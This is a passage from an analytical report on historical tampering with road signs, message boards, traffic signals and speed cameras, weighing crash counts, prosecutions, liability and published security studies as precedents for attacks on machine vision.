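In February 2012 Stonerock pleaded guilty to two counts of reckless homicide. In return, prosecutors dropped charges of involuntary manslaughter and tampering with a street sign (Associated Press, *Ohio teen pleads guilty in stop sign prank deaths*). The judge called his behaviour "childish and juvenile" and sentenced him to four years in prison (Associated Press, *Ohio teen gets 4 years in stop-sign prank deaths*, 2012). After he had served eight months, the judge suspended the rest of the sentence and imposed three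 years' probation, 40 hours of community service and a 9 p.m. curfew (WOUB, *Sentenced Shortened For Deadly Stop Sign Prankster*).

This case is much stronger evidence than the Florida case because the person responsible admitted the act and pleaded guilty to causing the deaths. Nobody alleged that he wanted a crash, but hiding a stop sign has no obvious effect except to make drivers miss it. A thief usually wants the sign itself, and the danger is a side effect.

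For the same reason, Stonerock's prank is closer to an adversarial alteration than theft is. He left the sign on its post and interfered only with what an approaching driver could see. The materials were cheap and took no skill to use. A covered sign may also go unnoticed for longer than a bare post, since a road worker glancing at it would still see something where the sign should be.

The resemblance is only partial, because Stonerock made the sign unreadable to people, whereas the researchers' stickers leave it readable to people but push software towards a wrong answer. A camera system might have been better or worse than Shea at recognising the sign, depending on how much of the red octagon was still visible. In Ma and colleagues' images, software recognised stop signs without lettering far more often than people did, so a cover that hides only the word STOP could be more dangerous for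 human drivers than for automated ones.

### Counting the deaths

A third death could be mistaken for the result of tampering. Tyller Myers, also 19, died when his pickup truck and a lorry collided on U.S. Route 20 in Norwalk, Ohio. HuffPost's *State Police* reported that officers found three stop signs in the back of the truck and believed he had stolen them from junctions along his route. But Myers had run a stop sign that was apparently still in place, so his death is not an example of a missing sign causing a crash. Nothing suggests that he meant to harm anyone.

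Only one survey has tried to count such crashes. In 1981 the National Safety Council asked American states how many fatal crashes over the previous five years they attributed directly to sign vandalism. According to the Federal Highway Administration manual, seven jurisdictions knew of 14 in total, and all the others replied that they had no information. The seven averaged one fatal crash each every two and a half years.

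A missing answer cannot be counted as zero crashes. The seven may have kept better records than the rest, or they may have answered because they had crashes to report. Their counts could also be too low, because an officer may not notice that a sign is missing, or too high, because an officer may assume that vandals took a sign that a car had knocked over. In Florida, five years of litigation did not settle the question. Any national estimate based on the 14 crashes has the same weaknesses.

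Go! Magazine later wrote that seven states that keep records attribute "an average of two deaths a year" to sign vandalism and theft. The article names no source, but the mention of seven states suggests the 1981 survey. Dividing 14 crashes by seven jurisdictions also gives two. If the figure came from that calculation, it was an average of two crashes per jurisdiction over five years, which someone misreported as two deaths a year.

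The figure is either too high or too low, depending on what the sentence means. Two deaths a year in each state would be about five times the surveyed rate of fatal crashes. Two deaths a year in all seven states together would be too low, because 14 fatal crashes in five years must have killed at least 2.8 people a year on average. The article also uses the present tense for figures that were more than thirty years old.

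The Federal Highway Administration manual separately lists 13 crashes attributed partly to sign vandalism. Twelve were fatal, killing 21 people.

| What had happened to the sign | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign stolen | 4 | 9 |
| Stop sign missing | 5 | 8 |
| Sign painted | 2 | 2 |
| Sign twisted | 1 | 1 |
| Not known | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 21 |

The manual describes a stolen, painted or twisted sign in seven of the crashes, which killed 12 people. In another five, the stop sign is listed only as "missing". Vandals may have taken those signs too, but a vehicle or a storm could have knocked some of them down. The list does not record how investigators decided that vandalism was involved, whether they found the vandals, or what the vandals wanted, so it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with a sign in order to cause a crash.

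The list is also not a random sample, because crashes that kill several people are more likely to reach the newspapers and the files. Three crashes, in Illinois, New Jersey and West Virginia, account for 12 of the 21 deaths. The list gives no dates, and some of its crashes may be among the survey's 14, so adding the two counts could include the same deaths twice.

At least nine of the 13 crashes involved a stolen or missing stop sign, and only two involved paint. One of those two, at a painted stop sign in Virginia, killed one person and injured three. The two paint crashes and the Ohio case are the closest precedents for an attack that leaves the sign standing but changes how it looks. They are too few to show whether defacing a sign is less dangerous than stealing it, especially since the proportions of defacement and theft vary so much from place to place. The Iowa counties recorded far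 less painting than theft, but in the manual South Carolina attributes 40% of its vandalism to paint and only 10% to theft.

### What prosecutors had to prove

Neither homicide prosecution required proof that anyone wanted a crash. Florida charged manslaughter by culpable negligence, which is roughly conduct so reckless that it shows a disregard for human life. In Ohio, reckless homicide means causing a death by consciously ignoring a serious risk, and involuntary manslaughter means causing a death by committing another crime, such as tampering with a sign.

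Courts have sometimes confused recklessness with intent. For years, Florida's standard jury instructions wrongly told jurors that manslaughter required intent. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial for one defendant after his lawyer raised the error in 2009, according to the ABA Journal's *Over 100 convictions reversed over faulty jury instructions on manslaughter*. The stop sign appeal was decided on other grounds.

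Whether a young sign thief consciously ignores a risk is debatable. Harris reports that most teenagers in the 1985 Iowa State University study were unaware of the potential dangers of sign vandalism. A thief who has never thought about crashes is careless but hasn't knowingly ignored the danger. The Ohio case had stronger evidence of recklessness, because the sign was hidden from drivers and a friend had said it was a bad idea.

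Prosecutors must also show that the tampering caused the deaths. A lawyer from the public defender's office, which represented Cole and Baillie, argued that the missing sign might not be to blame, because other drivers had got through the same junction unharmed. The Florida District Court of Appeal treated this as a matter for the jury. The argument seems weak as a general defence, since some drivers get past almost any road hazard unharmed, but it shows why a missing sign alone is not enough to convict someone of manslaughter.

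### The ordinary penalties for tampering

Laws against tampering are easier to apply because they do not depend on a crash. Most states based theirs on a section of the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law, that bans altering, defacing, knocking down or removing an official sign without authority. Section 321.260 of the Iowa Code applies only to people who act "willfully and intentionally", which excludes a driver who hits a post by accident. They need only intend to interfere with the sign, so a thief who never imagined a crash is still guilty.

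In 1992 Iowa's maximum penalty for tampering with a road sign was a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to Harris. Offenders also had to compensate the road agency, and a court could add community service if it was a stop or yield sign. The state had recently raised the penalty for possessing a sign to the same level, which helped prosecutors because they no longer needed to prove who had removed a sign found on somebody's wall.

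According to the Federal Highway Administration manual, Florida had a comparable ban on tampering in 1986 and a second law for barricades and detour signs. Prosecutors used neither law against the three defendants and charged them with grand theft and manslaughter instead. In South Carolina, tampering alone could bring one to five years in prison, and tampering that led to a death could bring two to thirty.

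The model law also bans interfering with a sign's "effective operation", but few states had adopted those words by 1986. The wording could matter for attacks on machine vision. Stickers probably count as altering or defacing a sign. An infrared pattern leaves no mark, so a court might struggle to find that it does either, but it would fit easily under a ban on interfering with how the sign works.

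Sign thieves rarely receive penalties near the maximum. The Iowa organisation that had about 40 illegally obtained signs and other devices could have faced $40,000 in fines for possession and a felony theft charge. It agreed to a $2,000 fine and 200 hours of community service, and the judge later suspended the fine at the prosecutor's request. Harris believed this was the first prosecution under the revised law. HuffPost mentions a Pennsylvania case in which thieves returned a stop sign fitted with a GPS tracker and paid $4,750, but avoided jail.

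People who work on the problem disagree about whether tougher laws would help. Harris wanted police and courts to treat sign vandalism as a crime, not like a speeding ticket. Many of the police at a 1983 workshop thought the penalties should be similar to those for traffic tickets. They argued that officers won't make arrests, and courts won't convict, if the punishment looks too harsh for the offence. None of the police there had known how common sign vandalism was, and the former head of a large state force said nobody had ever told him it was a problem in his area.

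The Florida sentences started a similar argument. The prosecutor hoped they would deter others, and pointed to young people in Tallahassee who had dropped a stop sign from a scavenger hunt because of the publicity. The public defender's office replied that local teenagers would have forgotten the case by the next day. Neither side offered more than anecdotes. The Iowa outcome suggests that the police may have been right about harsh penalties, but it is a single case.

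### When the road agency pays

Injured people often sue the road agency rather than the person who tampered with the sign, because the agency has more money and is easier to find. Governments used to have broad immunity from such claims. Congress gave up part of the federal government's immunity in 1946, and many states later gave up part of theirs.

According to the Federal Highway Administration manual, courts have generally held that an agency has no duty to put up a sign unless a law requires it or the place is unusually dangerous. Once a sign is up, though, the agency must keep it in reasonable repair. One case cost Louisiana more than $70,000 because its highway department had not replaced a warning sign that it knew, or should have known, was gone. Under that test, a report from any of the 11 people who noticed the fallen sign in Florida could have led the agency to put it back up,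 or helped show that the agency was liable if it did not.

Other cases cost more. A Michigan county road commission paid over $100,000 after failing to replace a missing stop sign. In Illinois, vandals had apparently removed the stop sign at a T-junction, and a car ran into the embankment opposite. The crash left a 16-year-old girl partly paralysed and blind in one eye, and the township paid her $330,000. In Washington state, where vandals had twisted a sign before a fatal crash, the settlement was $133,000, but the legal and court costs came to about $1.5 million.

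These costs give agencies a financial reason to replace vandalised signs as soon as possible, as the Traffic and Safety Informational Series advises, but much less reason to look for adversarial alterations. A bare post is obvious to anyone who drives past, but a road worker who sees a stop sign with a few odd stickers may reasonably think it still works. An injured passenger would find it hard to argue that the agency should have recognised the danger, at least until such attacks become common enough for agencies to expect them.

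Liability claims also suggest that the crash counts leave out many crashes. Of the 31 states that answered the 1981 survey, 17 reported claims over crashes that resulted from sign vandalism in the previous five years, and one of those states had more than 300 claims. Some of the claims were probably weak, since blaming a missing sign can help a driver who was at fault, and several claims can come from one crash. But most were presumably about injuries and damaged cars, which neither the survey's count of 14 crashes nor the manual's list of 13 was designed to cover.

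## Hacked message boards and traffic signals

Someone who takes over an electronic message board can give drivers a new instruction where they expect official warnings, whereas stealing a stop sign only removes an instruction. These boards, which engineers call dynamic message signs, may hang over motorways or stand on trailers beside roadworks, and road staff can change their text to warn of a closure, a queue or a crew at work. Pranksters in the United States have also been changing the text since at least 2007, often to warn of zombies. Traffic signals are a more dangerous target, but fewer cases are known, and the people responsible usually tampered with them for practical reasons rather than as a joke.

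### Why the boards were easy to change

A message board on a trailer has a small computer in a cabinet, and only a lock and a password keep a passer-by from changing the text. A hacking blog quoted by Fox News in 2009 reported that crews frequently left the panel unlocked and kept the factory password. That password is usually the same on every unit, and anyone can look it up. Even a locked cabinet was only a modest obstacle because the keys were sold online, as Bakhsh Kelarestaghi points out in the doctoral dissertation *A Risk Based Approach to Intelligent Transportation Systems Security* (2019).

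Control-room staff usually use telephone or data links to change the messages on the fixed boards over highways. If such a link is open to the public internet, an attacker can try passwords from another country.

Responsibility for securing a board is also not always clear. Wolfson (2009), in *Construction signs warn of zombies*, reported that a contractor owned the hacked boards in Austin, Texas, while the city was responsible for what they displayed. But a state official told Fox News that the city owned them. If officials were unsure who owned a board, they may also have been unsure who should change its password.

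### Zombies in Austin

In January 2009 someone reprogrammed two roadworks boards near the University of Texas at Austin. Drivers on Lamar Boulevard saw "Caution! Zombies Ahead!" and "Nazi Zombies! Run!!!" instead of a detour notice, according to a local newspaper report quoted in flyingpenguin's security blog post *Road Signs Hacked*. The messages stayed up for a few hours, until the construction project manager saw them on his way to work. Television crews filmed drivers slowing down to read them, but nobody reported a crash. Government Technology's *Hacked Austin Road Signs Warn of Zombies* adds that the boards' owner did not want to prosecute.

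The date of the prank is uncertain. Fox News gives 19 January, the abstract of KXAN's *Construction Signs Warn of Zombies* (2009) gives 26 January, and Construction Equipment Guide's *Hackers Disrupt Traffic With Signs* (2009) gives 28 January. Local reports put the prank on a Monday, which rules out the 28th. The 26th is more likely than the 19th, because the state official interviewed by Fox News had seen the sign on his morning commute, and 19 January was Martin Luther King Day, a public holiday. But Fox News describes only one board, at a different junction on the same road, so there may have been two pranks.

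Accounts of the password also differ, though they may not contradict each other. Fox News repeated the blog's general claim about factory passwords without establishing that the Austin boards still had theirs. City staff said the boards no longer had factory passwords. According to the newspaper report, a city employee who held one of the only two keys said the hacker had broken into both panels, bypassed the passwords, left five different messages and changed one of the passwords. The employee had to wait until 8 a.m. to ask the manufacturer how to undo the changes.

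He speculated that the culprit might be a computer genius from the university. The flyingpenguin post disputed this, because instructions had appeared online a few weeks earlier and, it argued, a changed password gave little protection on these boards anyway. City staff had an obvious interest in showing that they had been careful. Still, Wolfson and the Associated Press both reported a cut padlock, so the hacker probably did have to force the cabinet and then get past a password, using a method anyone could have read about.

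Within about a week, similar pranks appeared in two other states. On Monday 2 February, a board in a construction zone in Hamilton County, Indiana, read "RAPTORS AHEAD -- CAUTION". During the next morning's rush hour, drivers on Interstate 255 in Illinois saw a warning of daily lane closures "DUE TO ZOMBIES", according to the Associated Press' *Pranks involving zombie warning signs spread to Illinois* (2009). The real message was meant to protect a crew replacing guardrails. An Illinois highway engineer worried that the joke would distract drivers from hazards further along.

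The maximum fine was $250 in Illinois, $500 in Texas and $5,000 in Indiana, which also allowed up to a year in jail.

### "Hack by Sun Hacker"

On 30 May 2014 someone changed at least five highway boards in North Carolina to advertise a Twitter account. The boards were in or near Asheville, Winston-Salem and Wilmington, and on Interstate 77 near the Virginia border, according to Watauga Online's *NCDOT Assesses Security after Group Hacks Digital Road Signs* (2014). The messages read "Hack by Sun Hacker" and, in some versions, invited drivers to chat. WSOC, a local television station, said the messages were up for less than five minutes.

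Sources disagree on how many states he reached. Krebs on Security (2014), a security news site, counted North Carolina and two other states between 27 May and 2 June. Bakhsh Kelarestaghi names three others: New Jersey, Iowa and Wyoming. North Carolina's transport department confirmed that the same hackers had changed boards in Wyoming.

Krebs on Security published a notice about the attack from a centre that shares security information among American states. According to the notice, investigators in two states blamed weakly protected remote connections, which would have let the attacker in without cutting a padlock. In one of those states, they suspected a program that guesses passwords. In one state the attacker had also changed the passwords on the modems, so technicians had to restore the factory settings to get back in. The notice described him as a Saudi Arabian who had broken into databases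 in several countries, which Krebs on Security thought made him sound more skilled than he was.

The harm was mostly extra work. North Carolina sent crews to inspect all its digital road signs, scanned its network for other weaknesses and notified the FBI. The notice also warned that drivers often slow or stop to look at or photograph a hacked sign.

In early June, ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, issued *Daktronics Vanguard Hardcoded Credentials* (2014), an alert about the software that controls Daktronics highway boards. The alert relayed a report that the software contained a "hardcoded" password, meaning a built-in one that owners can't change. Daktronics replied that it was a default password, which owners could change when they installed a board. Within days, ICS-CERT issued a correction, *Daktronics Vanguard Default Credentials (Update A)*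 (2014).

A hardcoded password leaves every board exposed until the manufacturer rewrites the software, but an owner can change a default password the same day and is partly to blame for not having done so already. The corrected alert therefore advised owners to choose a strong password, take boards off the public internet and switch off remote services they did not need.

Neither version of the alert established that Sun Hacker got in with this password. Daktronics (2014) later wrote that the alert had named the password as the primary cause of the North Carolina incident, but the alert does not mention North Carolina. When Reuters asked whether the recent attacks had involved the reported flaw, a company representative declined to say.

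### A catalogue of known hacks

Bakhsh Kelarestaghi's dissertation has the fullest list of such incidents, a table he compiled from published research and news reports. Apart from the Sun Hacker campaign, the table has 17 entries, and in all of them someone physically reached the board.

| Year | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
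| Hacks with physical access | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

He classes 12 of the messages as amusing, three as offensive and two as both. In 13 cases the board had been warning of roadworks. In the first entry, from Boston in April 2007, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a board to say that it had been hacked. In New York in 2009 someone changed three boards in one day, and drivers who should have slowed down for construction instead saw messages such as "PARTY AT JULIE'S". A board in Loomis, California, warned of a loose gorilla.

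The table gives only a loose minimum. 6abc, a Philadelphia television station, lists five states with such pranks in 2009, and the table omits two of them, Pennsylvania and Maryland. It also omits San Francisco, where drivers saw "Godzilla Attack! Turn Back" in May 2014, according to Reuters' *After Godzilla attack US warns about traffic sign hackers* (2014). A prank that a contractor corrected before anyone photographed it would probably never have made the news.

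The table may also overcount incidents, because it lists Austin in both January and February 2009, which could be two reports of the same prank. Elsewhere the dissertation describes a "Nazi zombies" board in Austin in June 2010, although local reporters had quoted almost the same message in January 2009.

Bakhsh Kelarestaghi writes that hacks have become more frequent in recent years. His table gives little support for this, since the year with the most incidents was 2009. The table also stops in October 2015, more than three years before he submitted the dissertation, so it can't show whether the four incidents in 2015 were the start of a rise.

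The table lists distracted, worried and confused drivers as consequences, but no crashes. The dissertation nevertheless puts crashes in the top category for both likelihood and impact. The impact rating is reasonable, but the likelihood rating is based on general research about distraction, not on the incidents.

The absence of crashes in the 17 cases isn't very reassuring either. Even if those cases were a fair sample with complete follow-up, the true rate could be as high as one crash in every six hacks. And if a driver looked up at a message about zombies and hit the car in front, the police might have recorded only that the driver was inattentive.

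### What drivers say they would do

With Ermagun and colleagues, Bakhsh Kelarestaghi also surveyed drivers about how they would respond to a hacked board, in *Choice of speed under compromised Dynamic Message Signs*. In November and December 2018, 4,302 licensed drivers answered an online questionnaire. They lived in ten states and the District of Columbia, chosen mainly because boards there had been hacked relatively often. The researchers asked them to imagine driving towards a city centre on a 60 mph highway and seeing one of four messages. Two were plausible warnings, one of a road closure due to police activity and the other of heavy traffic due to an accident. The other two messages were "Read the News Today, Oh Boy!" and "Zombies ahead run!"

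More than 70% of respondents said they would slow down for the police closure, and the answers for the accident were similar. About half said they would ignore the absurd messages. In the dissertation, which draws on the same survey, about 65% said they would leave their planned route because of a plausible false message.

These are predictions people made at a computer. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and had to offer some groups more money to make the sample resemble the population. People may also overestimate how calmly they would drive past a zombie warning. In Austin, many drivers slowed down to read one. The researchers cite a driving-simulator experiment in which 32 people slowed significantly when they read messages unrelated to traffic.

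The answers about plausible messages are easier to believe, because drivers couldn't tell that the message was false and so were in effect describing how they respond to an ordinary closure notice. Drivers trust a hacker's believable message as much as they trust one from the highway agency.

Real hackers have mostly written absurd messages, which fewer drivers would act on. This suggests they wanted an audience rather than control over traffic. But part of the pattern may come from which hacks people notice. A warning about raptors is obviously fake, so somebody photographs it and calls a newspaper. A false "road closed" notice looks like the road crew's mistake, and the crew might correct it without suspecting a hacker. The recorded cases would therefore be mostly jokes even if some hackers had been more serious.

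Believable messages probably disrupt traffic more than absurd ones, because more drivers obey them. But an absurd message, such as a zombie warning, may still cause rear-end collisions. Even if half the drivers ignore it, some of the others may brake suddenly or reach for their phones, and the drivers behind them have to react.

### Green lights for sale

Many traffic signals have signal preemption, which lets an emergency vehicle request a green light. In a common version, a lamp on a fire engine flashes infrared light at a set rate, and a receiver on the signal responds by changing the lights. In the early 2000s anyone could buy such a lamp. The Washington Post's *Civilian use of MIRTs should get red light* (2003) complained that online sellers were offering them to ordinary drivers. The Michigan Legislature's *Traffic Light Changers*, an analysis of two bills to ban the lamps, put the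 price at $300 to $900.

The best-documented user lived in Longmont, Colorado. He told police he had bought his transmitter on eBay for $100 and that it had "paid for itself" in time saved over two years, according to Boing Boing (2006). City engineers noticed that signals at certain junctions kept losing their normal pattern, and that the same white pickup truck passed each time. The police fined him $50.

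Unlike the message-board hackers, he didn't want anyone to notice. He saved a little time on each trip and went undetected for two years, so his tampering lasted far longer than any zombie message. If the engineers had paid less attention, there might be no record of him, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how many drivers used these devices.

It is also the closest case here to an attack on machine perception. The receiver is a simple sensor that detects a particular pattern of light, and a driver with no technical training spoofed it with a lamp someone else had built. He did not touch the signal, and other drivers saw only the light change at an odd moment.

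Legislators acted mainly on the risk of harm. The Michigan analysis mentions a potential for serious accidents. When Senator Mike DeWine of Ohio introduced a federal bill, his spokeswoman said "the potential is there for abuse", according to Firehouse's *Traffic-Signal Change Devices a Concern*. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, mentions a reported incident in which an illegal transmitter took the right of way from an ambulance, but it gives no place, date or source, so the story may be only a rumour.

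Under the U.S. Code's *Traffic signal preemption transmitters* section, a driver who uses a transmitter without authority risks up to six months in prison, and someone who knowingly sells one to an unqualified user risks up to a year. A traffic engineer who commented on the Longmont case wrote that the ban had become law in August 2005, several months before the $50 fine. He added that equipment less than ten years old could usually identify the vehicle making the request, and that most modern systems kept a log. If so, casual misuse was already becoming harder.

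### Two engineers in Los Angeles

In August 2006 the Engineers and Architects Association, a union, was preparing a job action in Los Angeles. City managers feared that engineers might sabotage the traffic signals, so they temporarily blocked all engineers from the computer that controlled the lights. Two engineers, Gabriel Murillo and Kartik Patel, still gained access. Prosecutors alleged that they used a supervisor's credentials to send commands to the signal boxes at four important junctions, then changed the access codes so that their colleagues couldn't reverse the damage, according to The Register (2007).

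The two men knew where traffic was easiest to disrupt. Grad (2009) reported in *Engineers who hacked into L.A. traffic signal computer, jamming streets, sentenced* that they chose junctions close to freeways and major destinations, including one by the airport. The Register described long red lights on the busiest approaches. Olivarez-Giles (2008) wrote instead, in *Traffic engineers admit hacking*, that the men admitted disconnecting the control boxes. Whichever method they used, the signals took four days to restore fully, and nobody reported an accident.

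Each man pleaded guilty to one felony count of illegally accessing a city computer. They agreed to pay restitution and either spend 120 days in jail or do 240 hours of community service. In 2009 a judge sentenced them to two years' probation.

This is the clearest case of people setting out to disrupt traffic. They were insiders who needed no published guide, and the city failed to stop them even though it had anticipated the danger. They seem to have wanted traffic jams rather than crashes, since long red lights infuriate drivers but do not send cars into each other's path.

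### A live network in Michigan

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) examined whether an outsider could do the same. A Michigan road agency, which asked to remain anonymous, let the University of Michigan researchers test its network of just under 100 signals, which reported to a central server by radio. They found that the radio links were unencrypted and that the equipment still had its factory passwords. Once connected at one point, they could send commands to any junction on the network. With the agency's cooperation, they changed the lights on command at a real junction.

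But they could not turn all the lights green at once. Each junction has a separate safety device, the malfunction management unit, which monitors the controller's output. Engineers set the permitted combinations of lights by wiring them on a circuit board, so an attacker cannot change them over the network. If the controller's output includes conflicting greens or too short a yellow, the unit overrides the controller and makes the lights flash. At the junction in the test, the main road would then get flashing yellow and the side road flashing red.

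Engineers designed the unit to handle faulty equipment, but it also blocks the most dangerous attack. An attacker could still hold every light on red, cut the greens short or give one car a run of green lights. They could also trigger the flashing state. Somebody must visit the junction to reset it, so an attacker could disable signals faster than technicians could restore them. Someone who broke into the roadside cabinet could remove the unit, but would be more likely to get caught.

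The study covered only one agency's network, but the researchers had no reason to think it fundamentally different from others, and they believed that other systems had similar weaknesses. They pointed out that an earlier study of another manufacturer's equipment had found comparable flaws. This gives their view some support, but two studies can't show how common the problem was. Better support comes from the controller manufacturer, which told them that it followed the industry standard, and "it is that standard which does not include security".

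### Crossing buttons with famous voices

In April 2025, crossing buttons in several Silicon Valley cities played mocking imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg when pedestrians pressed them. Within days, buttons in Seattle were playing one of Jeff Bezos. Road staff can load new recordings onto such buttons wirelessly from nearby, so a hacker doesn't need to open a cabinet. The hackers probably got in, once again, through a factory password that nobody had changed.

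The pranksters evidently intended satire, and they replaced the buttons' recordings without taking control of the traffic lights. Sighted pedestrians could still look at the light, but the recordings are mainly for blind people, who may rely on them to know which street they are about to cross. The Seattle messages may have come from the same people or from imitators.

### Copying what others publish

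In the Austin case, imitation seems to have followed publication quickly. A guide appeared online, someone hacked the Austin boards within weeks, and copies followed in Indiana and Illinois about a week later. Jalopnik, a car blog with a monthly audience of 2.6 million, had republished the guide while asking people not to use it. In *Zombie Traffic Sign Hacking Spreads To Illinois*, it suspected its own readers. By early February 2009 it had collected pictures of 18 hacked boards, and a caption there linked their spread to the guide.

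Bakhsh Kelarestaghi's table has only five entries up to that point. If the pictures showed 18 genuine American hacks, the table omits nearly three quarters of them. But some of the pictures may have been older, foreign or edited, and Jalopnik had reason to exaggerate the influence of something it had published.

Publicity also changes what people report. A contractor who found a silly message before Austin probably just deleted it, but afterward the same message was part of a national story. Some of the apparent wave in 2009 may therefore be pranks that would have happened anyway. The students in Boston had managed without the guide two years earlier.

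The wording of the messages is better evidence of copying than the timing. A guide to changing the text doesn't explain why people wrote about zombies on boards in Illinois, Florida, Maine, South Carolina and Kentucky. Most of these pranksters had presumably heard about Austin, but some may not have. Zombies were popular in video games at the time, and the University of Florida had put a joke plan for a zombie outbreak on its website before someone hacked two boards in Gainesville.

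The Sun Hacker case also followed publication. Reuters reported that instructions for getting into the boards with default passwords had been posted online. The hacker also posted a picture of *Watch Dogs*, a video game in which players hack road signs, on Twitter on 27 May 2014, the day it came out. The notice to the states predicted that a small percentage of players would try hacking real systems. In Middlebury's *Infrastructure Hackers, Script Kiddies and “Watchdogs”*, Dan Gifford objected that this inflated a minor prank into a national threat and that weak security was the real problem.

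Bakhsh Kelarestaghi's table shows no wave of copycat incidents afterwards. The next entry is from January 2015, seven months later, and involved physical access. The table misses many incidents, so this is only weak evidence that the prediction was wrong.

The Michigan study caused a similar worry, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) warned highway agencies that the paper gave attackers enough information to repeat the work. But the researchers had written their own software and used the road agency's model of radio, which the manufacturer does not usually sell to the public. The zombie pranks took a guide and perhaps bolt cutters, and the Colorado driver did not even need a guide because he could buy the finished device. Published methods probably spread most easily when someone else has already done the difficult part, which matters for any forecast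 of attacks on machine vision.

Jalopnik's editor defended the guide as a way to make officials take security seriously. It had some effect. The manufacturer of the Austin boards sent customers a notice telling them to change the password and fit a padlock. Yet more than five years later, the federal advisory's first recommendation was still that agencies should never install equipment with its factory password.

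## Tampering with a clear motive: wartime signs, speed cameras and driverless cars

Students who steal stop signs rarely want drivers to miss them, but in wartime people have taken down and turned signs so that strangers would get lost. French motorists and protesters have smashed, burned and covered speed cameras to stop them working. Some of these cases fall outside the definition of tampering, because the British and Ukrainian authorities ordered the removal of their own signs, and a speed camera is neither a sign nor a signal. They still show what people do when they have a reason to thwart a person or machine that is reading the road.

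### Britain in 1940

On 30 May 1940, during the evacuation of troops from Dunkirk, the British government issued the Removal of Direction Signs Order. It applied to every direction sign readable from a road. The Home Secretary made the order under wartime emergency powers, according to Hansard (1941), the record of parliamentary debates. Chief police officers could exempt particular signs, and they decided whether to prosecute anyone who left one up. By July a member of Parliament was complaining that removal was slow and imperfect in places (Hansard, 1940).

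According to Yorkshire Milestones' *Foiling invaders*, crews dug up wooden signposts or took the arms off them, unscrewed enamel village signs, and buried some milestones in trenches. They chiselled the lettering off others, against their instructions.

The order also made travel harder for British drivers. In December 1940 the heads of the armed forces set up a sub-committee to find out how much delay it was causing. Its report, the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Signposts on the Road* (1941), raised only mild concerns. The Admiralty expected occasional serious delays, especially to supervising officers, but did not want to press the matter. The Ministry of Supply had received no serious complaints from its haulage contractors, though drivers who didn't know an area had lost time. Four days after the report, the Minister of Transport rejected a proposal to put back a third of the signposts.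 But by November 1942 signs were returning to important roads in towns, according to Hansard (1942), and from 1944 the government allowed them back in inland areas generally.

Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether the missing signs would have slowed its army, which presumably had maps. The nearest thing to a test came in September 1940, when three German spies landed in Scotland and two of them walked to Portgordon railway station. Wartime rules had removed the station's name board, so they had to ask where they were, and this made the staff suspicious, according to GNSRA's *Port Gordon Station*, a railway history page. The stationmaster phoned the police, though the spies also had wet shoes, mispronounced the name of their destination and tried to pay from a wallet full of banknotes.

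The missing name board forced the spies to talk to somebody, but it did not send them the wrong way. They might have given themselves away at the ticket window anyway. The third spy used a different station and got as far as Edinburgh before his arrest.

### Czechoslovakia in 1968

When Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, ordinary people tampered with the signs without approval from any highway authority. Time reported that farmers tore down or turned every road sign they could find, and that secret radio stations directed much of the wider campaign of obstruction. In Prague, residents painted over house numbers and swapped street signs when Soviet security officers came to arrest well-known liberals.

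In NZPA-Reuter's *Czechoslovaks Defiant*, a Reuters correspondent who drove from the Austrian border to Prague on about 23 August described signs that people had painted out, torn down or switched round. In half a dozen villages he passed a home-made sign pointing north-east to Moscow, 2,800 kilometres away.

There is much less evidence that any of this worked, and at most the altered signs delayed some units. In Time's best story, the farmers arranged a circular route that led a Polish division back to its own border after 36 miles. The magazine names no witness, and a division is thousands of soldiers, so a single lost column seems more likely. The Reuters correspondent, himself a foreigner, reached Prague without reporting any trouble finding it, and Soviet armour was already at a checkpoint on the outskirts.

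A turned sign can do more harm than a missing one because it sends drivers the wrong way without alerting them that anything is wrong. A driver who finds a bare post can stop and check a map. Local people can ignore both because they know the way. In that respect the Czechoslovak signs resemble an adversarial alteration, which also misleads one group of readers and leaves another largely unaffected.

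### Ukraine in 2022

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's state road agency, Ukravtodor, called on local governments and communities to take down road signs. It asked them to start with signposts and the names of settlements, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukravtodor calls for dismantling of road signs across the country* (2022). The agency argued that Russian troops had poor communications and could not find their way. The defence ministry made a similar appeal that also covered street names and numbers. NPR Illinois (2022) reported that it was then unclear how many signs had come down, although a photojournalist had photographed a road worker removing one.

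The most famous sign of the campaign, which appeared to tell Russian troops in obscene terms to go away, existed only in an edited image that spread widely online. Full Fact's *Sign telling Russian troops ‘go f*** yourselves’ was Photoshopped* (2022) established that the image was edited and that the road agency had posted it with its appeal. Anyone counting altered signs from photographs on social media would have included it by mistake.

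In December 2022 the agency's deputy head, Andrii Ivko, said that workers, contractors and volunteers had removed almost all the country's direction signs within one or two days, and that this had confused the enemy. His account in Media Center Ukraine's *At the start of the all-out war, we confused the enemy* (2022) weakens the second claim, because it places at least some of the confusion before the removal of most of the signs. Ivko said that some signs came down first, that Russian troops entering the Kyiv, Chernihiv and Sumy regions did not understand where they were, and that the agency ordered removal everywhere once it realised this.

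Poor maps are another possible explanation. In July 2022 Ukraine's security service announced that it had captured a Russian battalion's maps dating from 1969. They lacked a large district of Kharkiv built in the early 1970s, and somebody had drawn the Russian border on them in ballpoint pen, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians invaded Ukraine with maps from 1969* (2022). These maps came from a different region, and one battalion's maps are weak evidence about a whole army. The missing signs could still have had an effect, because soldiers with an old map need signs more than soldiers with a good one. Both claims come from Ukrainian agencies with an interest in making the invaders look lost.

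The British and Ukrainian governments wanted the enemy to take wrong turnings. Neither the British order nor the Ukrainian agency's priorities concerned stop signs or speed limits, and a crash at a junction would have been as likely to kill the governments' own citizens as the enemy.

### French speed cameras

France began installing automatic speed cameras in 2003, and people have attacked them from the start. A fixed camera is a form of machine perception, since it measures a passing vehicle's speed and photographs its number plate. In reply to a parliamentary question, *radars* (Le Fur, 2005), the government counted 487 acts of vandalism between June 2004 and May 2005. Vandals had broken the windows of 241 camera cabinets and painted graffiti on 167, and 33 needed replacing after fire or other destruction. Repairs cost about €3.7 million.

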